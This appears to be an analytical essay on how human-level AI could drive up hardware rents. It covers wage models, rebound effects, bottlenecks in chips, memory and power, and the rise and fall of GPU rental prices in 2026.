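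In Korinek and Suh's model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages stay high while labour is scarce relative to capital. Past a certain level of automation, people and machines become interchangeable at the margin, and wages drop to what an extra unit of capital produces. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) similarly finds that the wage of workers whom AI can replace equals the price of AI throughout the transition.

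Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes two paths that hardware prices could take during the transition. Both depend on the marginal value of computing, which is the output that one more unit adds and the amount a competitive market would pay that unit's owner. If AI can already do the work but there aren't enough chips, the marginal value starts high and falls steadily as people build more. If chips are plentiful but the software is missing, the marginal value can jump overnight when somebody invents software for a valuable new kind of work, because the existing chips then have a better use. A hardware overhang resembles the second case, so the rent on the machines may jump the day the software arrives.

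### Who gets the difference

The $250,000 figure is an estimate of what the work is worth. A commenter at Dwarkesh objects that the rent could be much lower, and expects competition among AI developers to hold it down. Customers, AI developers, chip owners and chipmakers could all get part of the gain.

When chips are scarce, competition among developers seems more likely to raise the rent. Suppose only one developer has a human-level AI engineer. It might need to pay $4 an hour per chip to outbid current users, and it would keep most of the $28.50 an hour that each chip then earns. If three developers have equally good systems, and each could use more chips than exist, they bid against each other until the rent is close to $28.50, and most of the profit goes to the chip owners instead.

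The large increase in the price of hardware could come when rivals catch up, months after the first human-level system appears. Patel similarly says that if one or two laboratories are well ahead of the rest, margins will rise more and the price of computing will rise less. But a leader that wants a large part of the world's chips can't keep the price down for long, because it has to outbid users whose work is more and more valuable.

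Cheap open models wouldn't stop hardware prices from rising. One reader of Patel thought that Chinese models, which anyone can download, would undermine his argument by offering similar services for far less. Another replied that running an open model also takes chips, so it costs more when chips do. A free human-level model would probably raise hardware rents faster than a proprietary one, since anyone could bid for a machine to run it.

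The Bitcoin network pays miners a set number of new coins, plus fees, however many machines compete for them. A commenter at Dwarkesh points out that adding machines therefore lowers what each one earns, until miners barely cover the cost of electricity, equipment and capital. When mining machines were scarce, some of the profit went to their manufacturer, Bitmain, and to the factories that made the chips. The total that AI can earn isn't fixed, so adding AI chips lowers what each one earns only if extra work becomes less valuable.

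### How quickly extra workers lose value

Economists often describe an economy's output with the formula

**Y = A × L^a × K^b**

where L is labour, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and A is the level of technology. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses it to show why pay might fall. If the number of workers grows while the number of offices, laboratories and railways stays the same, each new worker has less to work with and adds less output. With a capital share of 0.35, a is 0.65, and the value of one more worker changes in proportion to L^(−0.35).

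Digital minds could add little to the workforce at first. Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that an H100 takes half an hour to do one hour of an expert's work, on tasks that AI can already do. At that rate, the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could do the work of 8 million people, compared with about 1 billion human knowledge workers. The roughly 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 could do the work of 100 million. If hardware keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold, this workforce will grow tenfold about every 14 months.

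| Digital workers added to 1 billion people | Size of workforce | Value of one more worker | Patel's $250,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.1 times | 0.97 | $242,000 |
| 1 billion | 2 times | 0.78 | $196,000 |
| 10 billion | 11 times | 0.43 | $108,000 |

Even with 10 billion digital workers, a chip that ran one engineer would be worth more than six times the spot price Patel used. The workforce would have to grow about 2,300-fold before the chip's value fell to that price, so diminishing returns of this kind are too slow to overturn his argument in the first few years.

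The calculation favours Patel's argument by treating all workers as interchangeable. Ten million extra software engineers would add little to the world's labour but would greatly increase the supply of software engineers, so their pay could fall much further until copies could move into other work. The pay Patel starts from may also be unusually high. Another reader attributes it partly to the US cost of living and to limits on immigration, neither of which applies to a chip.

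The calculation is too pessimistic in another way, because it holds capital and technology fixed, while digital minds could help build factories and invent better methods. If capital also grew 11-fold, the value of a worker would return to its original level. Epoch AI doubts that capital could keep up at first, since the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge job.

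#### The reply from immigration

Patel anticipates the objection that millions of new engineers would lower the value of each one. Economists use the term "lump-of-labour fallacy" for the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work. He says skilled immigrants don't generally lower wages in the long run, because people specialise and innovate. He concedes that AIs might arrive too quickly and in too large a number for this to hold.

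His readers raised two objections on that point. Immigrants arrive over years, whereas a developer could start a million copies in a day. Immigrants also spend their pay on food, housing and much else, which creates work for other people, while AI workers aren't consumers. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because whoever receives the money the copies earn will spend or invest it. But if the owners invest most of it in more chips, that will create demand for chip factories rather than for whatever the copies produce.

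The immigration evidence also depends on time, because in the formula above, wages recover from an increase in population when capital grows to match it. Capital can keep up when immigration adds 1% to the workforce each year, but we have no example of it keeping up with a workforce that grows tenfold in 14 months. Epoch AI also notes that avoiding the lump-of-labour fallacy guarantees only that there is something for everyone to do, not that the work pays well.

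#### Work that has to wait for the physical world

A software engineer is the most favourable example Patel could have chosen, because a computer can do the whole job and test the result. A commenter on Patel's site contrasts this with medicine, where AI might design drugs almost instantly but doctors would still have to give them to patients and wait for the results. If a hospital can run ten trials a year, an eleventh drug design is worth very little that year, however cheaply a chip produced it. The same commenter thinks that even the value of a chip used for coding could drop from $250,000 to $50,000 a year once AI had taken over the work, though $50,000 is still three times the spot price.

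*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a reason why physical limits could last. Moravec's paradox is that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, often take far more computing than mathematics and logic, which people find hard. In Restrepo's model, each kind of work takes a certain amount of computing, and AI eventually takes over all the essential work because the supply of computing grows without limit. If physical tasks need a lot of computing relative to the supply, people may keep doing them for a long time. Digital minds would then be plentiful in office work, and their value would depend on how many people were available to carry out their plans.

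Physical limits reduce the most that anyone would pay to rent chips in the later stages, when a shortage of thinking no longer delays projects. They matter less at the start, because there is a lot of purely digital work and few chips to do it.

### Whether better software lowers the rent

Suppose new software lets every chip do three times as much work. Each unit of work then needs a third as much hardware, but each chip's owner has three times as much work to sell. The chip's rent will rise if the price of a unit of work falls by less than two-thirds.

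If the demand for work has an elasticity of 2, tripling the amount of work lowers its price to 58% of what it was, and a chip earns 1.7 times as much as before. With an elasticity of 1 the two effects cancel out. With an elasticity of 0.5 the price of work falls to a ninth, and the chip earns only a third as much. In general, if efficiency rises by a factor m and ε is the elasticity of demand for the work, then

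**rent per chip changes by m^(1 − 1/ε)**

as long as the number of chips is fixed and all of them do this kind of work. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound. Rent rises when the rebound is more than proportional.

The rebound effect should be large while digital workers are still few. In the Epoch AI formula, a threefold gain in efficiency increases the number of digital workers from 100 million to 300 million and lowers the value of each by 6%, so a chip earns 2.8 times as much. If there are 10 billion workers to begin with, a chip still earns 2.1 times as much. Better software therefore probably raises the rent of a chip that does human-quality work, even as it makes the work cheaper. The exception would be a narrow task for which demand is limited.

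In Esposito and Zhang's model, a company gives a task to AI only if computing and human review together cost less than having a person do it. Suppose a person would need an hour, at $60, and checking the AI's work takes ten minutes, or $10. The company will then spend up to $50 on computing, which buys 20 chip-hours at $2.50 each but only 2 at $25. If software efficiency doubles, a task that used to need 4 chip-hours needs only 2, so it becomes worth giving to AI even at $25 per chip-hour, and companies that had no use for AI start to compete for chips.

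Computing gets more expensive as companies use more of it, which offsets part of the benefit of greater efficiency. Esposito and Zhang simulate a 50% gain in computing efficiency together with a fall in the effort of starting new projects. Fifteen years later, people consume 8.0% more than before if the supply elasticity of computing is 4, but only 5.7% more if it is 0.25.

#### When the rent disappears

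A fixed number of chips doesn't guarantee a lasting scarcity rent. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) compares two economies in which nobody can add more computing.

In the first case, customers want a set amount of the product, and better technology gets more out of the same chips. Capacity eventually far exceeds what anyone needs, and in Song's simulation the total rent on computing falls from 64 to less than 0.00001. In the second case, the chips put a hard limit on output and customers still want more, so the rent rises from 446 to 607. The units are arbitrary and Song chose the inputs, so only the direction of each change matters. The first case corresponds to an elasticity of zero in the formula above. The second is closer to a world in which programmers can't reduce the memory each copy needs and there is always more work for another copy to do.

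Song also considers what happens if AI work becomes so cheap that people spend less on it in total. In the model, they spend part of the savings on things that nobody can make more of, such as land in good locations, and the price of those things rises. A household's rent could therefore go up even as AI services become nearly free. If people instead buy so much cheap AI work that they spend more on it in total, the price of land falls.

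### Who is priced out

When chip-hours become more expensive, the uses that earn the least per chip-hour stop first. Patel expects this to happen to AI-generated short videos, among other popular uses. AI is cheap compared with people today partly because it can't do much of what the best people do. If a chip could run an AI that did an engineer's job, it could be used for work that earns more.

Several readers replied that such uses need less and less computing as software improves. If the rent of a chip rises tenfold but software becomes three times as efficient each year, making the same video costs about as much after two years as it did before the increase, and less after that. Simple uses would therefore be more expensive only temporarily, provided that their customers are content with today's quality.

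Higher hardware prices would make it harder for companies to train models from scratch. Running 100,000 H100s for 100 days costs $600 million at $2.50 an hour per chip and $6.8 billion at $28.50. A developer whose existing models earn $28.50 an hour from each chip could pay the higher amount, but newcomers without revenue and academic researchers probably couldn't.

Weaker models could also lose their customers, even though they are cheaper to license. Suppose a task takes one chip-hour with the best model and two with a weaker one that is free to license. At $2 per chip-hour, the weaker model costs $4 to run, so the owner of the best model can charge a fee of up to $2. At $20 per chip-hour, the fee can be as high as $20. Patel compares this to the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to a good product and a poor one makes the good one relatively cheaper. His conclusion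 depends on the best model needing the least computing per finished task. A commenter at Dwarkesh doubts that it does, because smaller open models often do well per dollar, and running ten copies of one might be a better use of a chip than running one copy of a leading model. Another replies that even a thousand copies of the smaller model would never finish some tasks. Expensive chips would favour small models for tasks they can finish with less computing, and large models for tasks the small ones can't finish.

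Sellers of AI have already begun to ration it. BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic started moving its business customers from flat fees to a base fee of $20 per user plus a charge for every token, and linked the change to a shortage of computing. OpenAI made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent. People on a flat fee can use AI for things they hardly value, which a charge per token discourages. BCG thinks prices could next vary during the day, as wholesale electricity prices do, which would shift work that can wait to cheaper hours.

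Digital minds could be priced out as well. If an older mind earns less than the newest model would on the same machine, the machine's owner has a reason to replace it. Shulman and Bostrom think this pressure could cause obsolete minds to be erased very often, which would matter morally if those minds had interests.

Expensive hardware protects human workers. In the example from Esposito and Zhang's model, raising the price of a chip-hour from $2.50 to $25 gives people back every task that needs between 2 and 20 chip-hours. Restrepo finds that once AI can do all essential work, a person who competes with it earns the value of the computing needed to replace them. If replacing someone takes a chip that rents for $250,000 a year, that person can still earn about $250,000, but their pay falls to about $6,000 if the rent falls to $6,000.

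Restrepo also argues that workers as a group needn't end up poorer than before AI, because they could keep producing for one another as they did before. The argument fails if they also need scarce resources, such as land or energy, for which they would have to outbid the machines. Epoch AI expects workers to run into such limits eventually, and guesses there is about a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years. People could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity, but those who owned no chips, land or shares would depend on those who did.

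## How fast supply can grow, and what prices did in 2026

Demand from digital minds can keep hardware expensive only until manufacturers catch up. Even very high rents for hardware can't increase the supply immediately, because new machines depend on factories, building sites and power lines that take years to complete.

### The delay at each stage

Lithography machines print the patterns for AI chips onto wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Patel expects a shortage of these machines to hold back new chip factories until at least 2030.

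A new factory takes about two years to bring into operation, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Even a finished factory can run short of materials. Chip makers cool their equipment with helium, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. Since then, chip makers have relied on stocks and other suppliers.

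The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory beside it. A gigabyte of this memory takes three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have over 1,000 by 2027. Memory makers are building new factories, but the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that the memory shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. The next step is packaging, which encloses the chip and adds power connections and cooling. Packaging was one of the limits on the supply of high-end chips in 2025, and memory became another in the second half of that year.

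Finished chips need a building and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The electrical equipment can take longer, and a grid connection longer still. Rystad Energy's *Demand surges, supply strains* (2026) gives slightly different waiting times from the IEA, so the table shows both where they differ.

| Stage | Delay or limit |
|---|---|
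| Lithography machines | Short supply until at least 2030 (Patel) |
| New chip or memory factory | About 2 years (IEA) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortage until at least the end of 2027 (IEA) |
| Packaging | One of the limits on high-end chips in 2025 (IEA) |
| Gigawatt-scale data centre | About 2 years (Epoch AI) |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years (IEA), over 160 weeks (Rystad Energy) |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years (IEA), order books full for 3 years (Rystad Energy) |
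| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years (IEA), 5 to 7 years in key markets (Rystad Energy) |

A developer can order transformers while builders lay the foundations, so these waits overlap, and the longest one determines when the chips can run. A company that ordered everything in December 2026 and waited five years for a grid connection would start its chips at the end of 2031, though they might have been ready three years earlier.

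Decisions already made will therefore determine nearly all the hardware that comes into use in 2027 and 2028. If human-level software arrived tomorrow, high rents would lead to many more orders but few extra machines for about two years.

Memory supply roughly limits growth in the meantime. The IEA cites analysts who think current production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. With GB200 chips, that comes to about 30 million H100-equivalents. If the industry kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would add 33 million in 2026, which is close to that limit, and over 80 million in 2027. To sustain that growth, memory makers would have to beat the analysts' estimate, or newer chips would have to do far more computing with the same memory and power.

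### Electricity

*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes power grids, rather than chips, as the bottleneck in the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026. It counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Filled with GB200s, these sites could run about 60 million H100-equivalents, somewhat more than all the AI chips likely to exist at the end of 2026.

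Many of these sites may open late or never. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more electricity than the market's current peak demand, according to *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. The 50 gigawatts alone is roughly Britain's peak demand.

*Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) reports that data centres would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts, in the outlook's scenario based on governments' stated policies. The spending involved is about $4 trillion. A cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers, so that sum would pay for 80 to 100 gigawatts if all of it went to such sites.

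Developers can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that grid delays in the United States and Europe have led developers to plan gas-fired plants beside their data centres. Many intend to run these only until they are connected to the grid, but BloombergNEF warns that the plants may be too profitable to switch off. Developers who already have turbines on order can save years by building their own plants, but those who order now may wait three to five years for turbines and save little time.

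### Where threefold growth comes from

Patel puts the growth of a leading laboratory's computing at about threefold a year. He gets this by multiplying three sources of growth:

- Better chips produce 1.4 times as much computing from the same wafers.
- New factories raise the output of leading-edge wafers 1.2-fold.
- AI companies take over wafers that would have gone into phones and other products, which raises AI's share of the output 1.8-fold.

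**1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 ≈ 3**

Better chips and new factories can keep adding to growth for years, but AI's share of the wafers can't exceed 100%. Patel estimates that share at 60% on N3, the 3-nanometre process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and expects it to reach 86% by the end of 2027. Another 1.8-fold increase from 60% would require 108% of the wafers. The table shows how growth slows as the share approaches 100%, assuming each step takes a year.

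| AI's share of leading-edge wafers | Growth from the larger share | Total yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 33% to 60% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 60% to 86% | 1.43 | 2.4 |
| 86% to 100% | 1.16 | 2.0 |
| No wafers left to take | 1 | 1.7 |

Over three years, computing would grow 27-fold if it tripled each year, but less than fivefold if it grew by a factor of 1.7 each year.

The ceiling is less firm than the table suggests. N3 is only one process, and AI companies can still take wafers from other products on the older process that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use. A chip designer could also get more than 1.4 times the computing from a wafer in a good year. But phone makers won't give up every wafer, so a 100% share is out of reach.

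#### Checking the figures

Patel's threefold figure is for a leading laboratory. Epoch AI found growth of 2.5-fold a year for the industry, but a leading laboratory can grow faster than that by taking a larger share of the chips. Sevilla estimated in May 2026 that the world's computing capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, but these estimates included some of the faster growth of earlier years.

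Forecasts suggest that growth in chip shipments will slow. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, cites a June estimate by JPMorgan that chip makers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025. Shipments would therefore grow 61% in 2026 and 43% in 2027. If each year's chips were 1.4 to 1.5 times as powerful as the previous year's, the computing power shipped would grow by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 in 2026 and 2.0 to 2.1 in 2027.

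Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer TPUs are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled. A jump like this depends on when a new model goes into production, so it isn't a reliable guide to the yearly trend.

The IEA's electricity forecast gives a check that doesn't depend on wafers. In its main scenario, AI data centres use more than three times as much electricity by 2030. Tripling in five years is growth of about 1.25-fold a year. If computing per watt also improves 1.4-fold a year, total computing grows about 1.7-fold, the same rate that Patel's figures give once AI has no more wafers to take. The agreement is partly luck, because the 1.4 is Patel's figure for wafers and may not hold for computing per watt. But it would be surprising if the world kept tripling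 its computing every year while the power for it grew by a quarter a year.

Even at 1.7-fold growth a year, the number of copies could rise quickly. If software efficiency also keeps improving threefold a year, the work the world's chips can do would grow about fivefold a year. Whether that is enough depends on how fast demand grows. Sevilla put growth in token demand at roughly tenfold a year, based on Google's traffic and an estimate for all providers. Either trend could change, and Sevilla called the demand estimates highly uncertain.

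### Rents up to October

Chip rents rose for most of 2026. Patel wrote in July that spot prices, the rates for renting chips at short notice, had risen more than 40% since February. Press reports later put the rise between January and October at 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100.

Both figures roughly fit other prices, though the gap between them looks odd because an H200 is an H100 with more memory. An H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in October, so a 35% rise implies about $2.03 in January. That is between the $1.70 SemiAnalysis reported for one-year contracts in October 2025 and the $2.35 it reported for March 2026. Parekh gives a market rate of $6.53 for the H200 in late November. A 160% rise ending near that level would mean a January price of about $2.50.

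If these figures are comparable, renters paid about a quarter more for an H200 than for an H100 in January, and well over twice as much by the autumn. Long-running agents need a lot of memory, which could explain a rising premium for it. But the figures come from different dates and may use different measures, and H100 prices alone vary enormously between sellers.

*Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* (Scott, 2026) reports, for example, that Nebius, a cloud company that rents out chips, raised two of its hourly prices by more than 50% between May and 1 October, from $2.95 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $6.10 to $9.50 for the newer B300. These hourly prices apply to only a small part of the company's business, so they overstate what most customers pay. Nebius's managers said they could immediately sell all of their 2027 capacity on the terms of their latest contracts.

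#### Why a large cluster costs more

A leading developer needs many machines in one place and has to protect its models and its customers' data, so it can't do its work on scattered chips that happen to be available. According to Patel, Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, a mixture of GB200s and GB300s. That comes to about $8,200 a chip each month, or $11.20 an hour, roughly twice the spot price at the time.

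Scale and security don't explain the whole premium. By autumn, SpaceX was asking $15 to $15.50 an hour for small Blackwell clusters, more than Google paid for its huge one. The smaller customers had come later, when chips were scarcer, and had less bargaining power. The date of a contract can matter as much as the size of the cluster, so an average of existing contracts is a poor guide to what the next chip will cost.

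### Memory and ordinary computers

Memory prices rose much more than rents. The IEA reports that memory prices increased about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Memory stocks fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks' over roughly the same period.

Because high-bandwidth memory takes three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, switching production to it makes the shortage worse for everyone else. Suppose memory makers use 100 wafers for ordinary memory and switch ten of them to high-bandwidth memory. They lose a tenth of their ordinary memory and gain only a third as many gigabytes for AI as they gave up. If AI takes 69% of the main kind of computer memory in 2027, as forecast, other buyers will be left with 31%.

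Buyers of AI chips can afford higher memory prices better than buyers of laptops can. Doubling the cost of the memory in a B200 would add about $3,000, roughly a tenth of the chip's price or less. A laptop maker who used to spend $30 on the memory in each machine would spend $300 after a tenfold rise, enough to wipe out the profit on a cheap model. Manufacturers with long contracts pay less than the market price for a while, but eventually they have to raise prices, fit less memory or sell fewer machines.

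People who never use AI are therefore already paying for some of its growth. When AI companies take wafers that would have gone into other products, fewer of those products get made, and the people who still buy them pay more. If digital minds could do a person's job, their owners could outbid ordinary computer makers by an even wider margin.

### The fall in November

By the end of November, the market had weakened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". "Overhang" here means servers that nobody had bought or rented, not hardware that could run human-level AI once the software exists.

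How far rents fell depends on the type of contract. *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社), cites The Information's finding that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks. It also reports a smaller drop for Eugene Cheah, the chief executive of Featherless AI, who had just leased B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below October's average. Prices for short rentals come from Ornn, a rental platform that keeps an index of actual deals.

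| What people rent | Fall | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Some advanced Nvidia chips, for several years | 30–40% | A few weeks |
| B200 and B300, for three to five years (Featherless AI) | 20% | Compared with October |
| Small Blackwell clusters at SpaceX | 20–35% | November |
| B300, Ornn's index | 24% | Since mid-October |
| H200, Ornn's index | 16% | Since early November |
| B200, Ornn's index | 9% | Since early November |

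SpaceX's new price of $10 to $12 an hour is about what Anthropic and Google already paid for their large clusters. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that, according to brokers, some AI start-ups were quietly looking for others to take over their servers.

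According to Parekh, B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August, even though Anthropic cut its token prices by 49% over the same months. Cheaper tokens may have increased use enough to make each chip more valuable, as happens when demand is elastic. Anthropic may also have accepted a smaller profit.

#### What could explain it

More chips did reach the American market. In November the US government stopped Chinese companies from using advanced Nvidia chips through data centres in South-East Asia, so the owners of those data centres began to look for customers in the United States. This explains how prices could fall within weeks, even though new factories take years to build. Part of the fall was therefore local, because moving a chip from one customer to another doesn't add to the world's supply.

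Expectations probably matter more for the long contracts. A large wave of Nvidia's next chips is due in 2027, and renters don't want to lock in today's rent for three years if it will soon fall. Suppose a chip rents for $6 an hour. If renters expect no change, they will pay $6 an hour for a three-year contract. If they expect the rent to fall 40% a year, they expect it to average $3.92 over the three years, so they will pay 35% less for the contract even though today's rent hasn't changed. B200 prices fit this pattern, with short rentals falling by only about 9%. The B300 fits less well because its short rentals fell by 24%.

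Credit could have the same effect on long contracts. Large cloud companies and specialist firms planned to invest $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than the year before. The IEA expected this to use up almost all of the large companies' cash earnings, making them rely more on borrowing. When loans get more expensive, a start-up can't sign for as many chips. But in the long run, higher interest rates push rents up because they raise the cost of owning a machine. Credit can therefore help explain a sudden drop but not a lasting one.

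Overbooking is harder to measure. In a shortage, a company has a reason to reserve more chips than it needs, because it might not get any later. Once the shortage eases, it tries to pass on the extras, and chips that looked busy appear on the market all at once. The brokers' accounts fit this pattern well, but they concern start-ups, and the leading developers use far more hardware. Sevilla's estimates from May also suggest that some of the demand may have been precautionary, since the range for demand (200 million to 4 billion tokens a second) overlapped with the range for supply (500 million to 20 billion).

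Chip age explains less of the price fall than it first seems to. Anthropic gave up H200s, which are older, but 50,000 of them make up only about 0.1% of the world's AI computing. If obsolescence were the main cause, older chips should have lost the most value. Instead, on Ornn's index, the B300, the newest of the three chips, fell the most, although its fall is measured from an earlier date.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the company's price cut but said that rents for the large clusters used in training were still rising. If he is right, small clusters may have become plentiful while large ones stayed scarce. That would affect training but have little effect on running separate copies. Musk's claim warrants some caution because SpaceX has large clusters to rent.

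A lack of finished data centres could also leave servers unsold, because buyers can't run them without power. That would lower the price of new chips but raise the rent of chips already running, since fewer new chips could start running and compete with them. Rents fell, so construction delays can't be the main cause.

Prices most likely fell because supply on the American market grew modestly and expectations for 2027 changed sharply. Overbooking probably made them fall faster. A collapse in the use of AI seems unlikely, since short rentals of the B200 still cost far more than in August.

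These months are evidence that rents don't have to stay high until new factories open. Within a few weeks, owners can move chips to new customers, and companies that reserved too many can let them go. We can't tell from this period what would happen to rents if a chip could replace an engineer, because no chip can do that yet.

A fall in rents can also reduce later supply. Cloud companies earn less from each chip, so they order fewer, and Nvidia may have to cut its prices. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, thought the decline in prices had only just begun. The bank Mizuho had estimated that price cuts of 4% to 13% could reduce Nvidia's profit margin by 4 to 12 percentage points. If chip makers and their suppliers respond by delaying new factories, they could make the next shortage worse.

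### The long run

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. A common rule of thumb is that the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. By Epoch AI's figure, chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, so computing gets about a third cheaper. If cumulative output grows 2.5-fold over the same year, or about 1.3 doublings, the cost falls by about 26% per doubling.

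Slower growth would then mean slower learning. If output grew 1.7-fold a year, it would complete only about three-quarters of a doubling each year, and the price of computing would fall by about 20% a year instead of 33%. This is a rough guide at best, because chips improve through research as well as factory practice, and prices include profit. But a shortage of wafers would probably slow the fall in costs as well as the growth in quantity.

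Predictions of lasting scarcity have a poor record. The best-known example is Ehrlich's lost bet against Simon, though Patel notes that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades. Shortages can last ten years, and a forecaster can be right about the direction of prices but wrong about the timing. Patel's July forecast that computing would get more expensive looked right for three months and doubtful in the fourth.

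Buyers of computing can also make do with fewer new chips by running smaller models, keeping old chips longer or delaying work until an hour when prices are lower. Programmers can keep reducing the computing that each task needs. These options limit the harm a shortage can do, though they don't increase the supply of lithography machines.

Much further ahead, AI systems and robots could run the factories, and Patel expects that prices would then fall close to the cost of materials and tools. That would be a large drop, since a B200 sells for about five or six times what it costs to make. Even that manufacturing cost is somewhat inflated, because chip makers bought the memory during a shortage.

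If hardware got cheaper, electricity would become a larger part of the cost. A GB200 with its share of the other equipment uses about 2.1 kilowatts, which costs 21 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The largest cloud companies pay $1.73 an hour to own and run a B200. If the hardware cost almost nothing, the electricity would still cost about an eighth of that, unless power got cheaper too.

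Digital minds couldn't remove every delay in expanding supply. They could design better factories and plan the work, but somebody would first have to build the robots to do it. Other delays, such as public hearings, come from people, and better engineering doesn't shorten them. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition from local residents and similar obstacles blocked or delayed 20 American data-centre projects worth $98 billion.

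The IEA expects the physical limits to start to ease after 2030. If human-level software arrives in 2027, the available hardware will depend mostly on orders that companies have already placed, and chip owners could collect high rents for several years. If it arrives in the late 2030s, new factories and power lines may already be in place, and robots may be able to build the next ones faster.
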